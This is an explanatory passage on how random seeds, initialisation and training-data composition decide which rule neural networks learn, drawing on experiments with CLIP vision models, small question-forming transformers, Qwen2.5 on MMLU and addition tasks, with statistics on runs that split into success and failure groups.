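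The same architecture failed with one kind of initialisation and succeeded with another, so the failure wasn't due to misspecification. But the CLIP weights contain information from a huge amount of additional data, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of initialisation from that of the data.

The five seeds give a cleaner comparison because all began with the same CLIP weights. Four runs were nearly perfect on all three new kinds of image, while the fifth was much worse on all three. The runs of ResNet-50 with CLIP weights, trained on handwritten characters, split similarly into three good and two bad. Five runs give only a rough idea of how often training fails, since one bad run in five is compatible with a true failure rate from below 1% to about 72%.

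Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the order of the training data decides whether a network finds the general solution, since the pretrained weights were the same in every run. The pretrained weights therefore can't explain the split, but each network also received a new linear classifier. If the seed also determined that layer's starting weights, they could have contributed, as in the BERT experiment. In either case, a small difference between runs was enough to decide whether a network could recognise sameness in general.

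Changing the training images had an even clearer effect. In the set of coloured shapes, identical objects matched in colour, texture and shape, and different objects differed in all three. As with the two inputs in Example B, the training data did not show which property mattered. The CLIP version of ViT-B/16 learned this set perfectly but scored 50% on squiggles. It classified two objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes as the same 89% of the time. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained it on plain grey shapes instead, it did so 2% of the time.

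### How training data change the agreement between seeds

If the seed matters because the data allow several solutions, changing the data should change how much models trained with different seeds differ. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this with small transformers that turned statements into questions. For "The dog will chase the cat that can swim", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the same question, because both are "will". For "The dog that can swim will bark", only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question, because moving the first produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

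All the questions in the training data were compatible with both rules. The data also included a second task, in which the model simply repeated a statement. Qin and colleagues changed only these copied statements and trained 50 seeds on each version. Every model scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind. On questions that distinguished the rules, the results depended on the copied statements:

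- With no copied statements, or only ones where extra clauses came at the end, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule.
- With only statements that had a clause in the middle, like the one about the swimming dog, the seeds strongly favoured the correct rule.

The same architecture learned the correct rule once the copied statements changed, so the hypothesis space contained it. Without that result, someone might blame the hypothesis space for the runs in which every seed failed.

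The experiment also shows that runs with different seeds can agree because of inductive bias, even when the data don't determine the answer. Copying a statement doesn't show how to form a question, so both rules still fitted all the questions in every version. The copied statements made one rule easier to learn without excluding the other.

More runs became unstable with mixtures of the two kinds of statement. Their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect, but their accuracy on the distinguishing questions rose and fell during training, so their final score also depended on when training stopped. The stable runs always ended at 0% or 100% on the distinguishing questions, and with some mixtures different seeds reached opposite extremes.

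Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct grammatical structures in the copied statements, using only statements with a clause in the middle. With fewer than 5 structures, models memorised them and couldn't apply the correct rule to unfamiliar ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and results varied between seeds. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the correct rule. But when 99% of the statements had their extra clauses at the end, greater variety led models with different seeds to settle on the same wrong rule.

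Qin and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to larger models. Their sentences came from a simple artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 words.

### Scores that fall into two groups

An average can be misleading when scores collect at two extremes. If a share p of the runs scores 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 100p%, which may match no run's score. The standard deviation is 100√(p(1 − p)) percentage points, which is 50 points when p = 0.5 and 30 when p = 0.9. Changing the data can alter this spread simply by making one outcome more common.

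Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such groups in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Pretraining it many times would have taken a lot of compute, so they randomised the weights of its final attention layer and output layer and continued training from there, with 80 seeds for each data mixture. The mixtures combined news articles with four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

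When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter version already reached that level at 10%. So most of the split reflects whether a model learned the answer format rather than how much it knew.

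Across runs, the training loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak, while the loss on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. The training loss is an average over all the text, so runs can have the same training loss and still differ in a skill that affects only a small part of the text.

Adding data that favoured the correct rule didn't always make the seeds generalise alike. Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-forming experiment with 80 seeds and found both groups even when all the copied statements favoured the correct rule. They suggest that these statements may not have been varied enough.

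### Larger models can agree less

Zhao and colleagues also changed the size of the question-forming model, with 90% of the copied statements favouring the correct rule. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on the distinguishing questions. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The researchers think the smaller networks lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. If so, enlarging the model replaced an error that looks like misspecification with one that depends on the random seed.

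Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in addition. They trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks of every width were perfect at the lengths they were trained on but never succeeded on the longer sums. Deeper networks succeeded with some seeds and failed with others. The smallest size at which any run succeeds is an upper limit on the capacity the task requires, but most runs of that size may still fail.

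A developer who trains only one network could therefore decide that the model is too small when another seed would have worked. Even ten failures aren't conclusive, because if one run in ten succeeds on average, ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time.

Averaging over seeds isn't always the right fix either. A majority vote of five independent runs will follow the correct rule 94% of the time if 80% of runs have learned it, but only 6% of the time if 20% have. For the BERT models, which were right on only 19% of the swapped pairs on average, a vote would probably do worse than the best single run. It would be better to choose a run by testing it on examples on which the solutions give different answers. Ordinary validation data can't reliably distinguish the solutions. In Jordan's experiments with BERT-base, the top 15% of seeds on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average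 even on ordinary test data.

Some seeds may also differ because they learn the same ability at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia language models throughout training, with ten seeds at each of the five sizes that van der Wal and colleagues used. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at times that varied randomly between runs. Each appeared when a model learned the *attention patterns* a task requires, meaning which earlier words to draw on when predicting the next one. Two seeds compared at the same step may therefore differ because one has not yet learned a pattern that it would learn with more training. In the stable runs of Qin and colleagues, by contrast, the models had already settled on one rule or the other.
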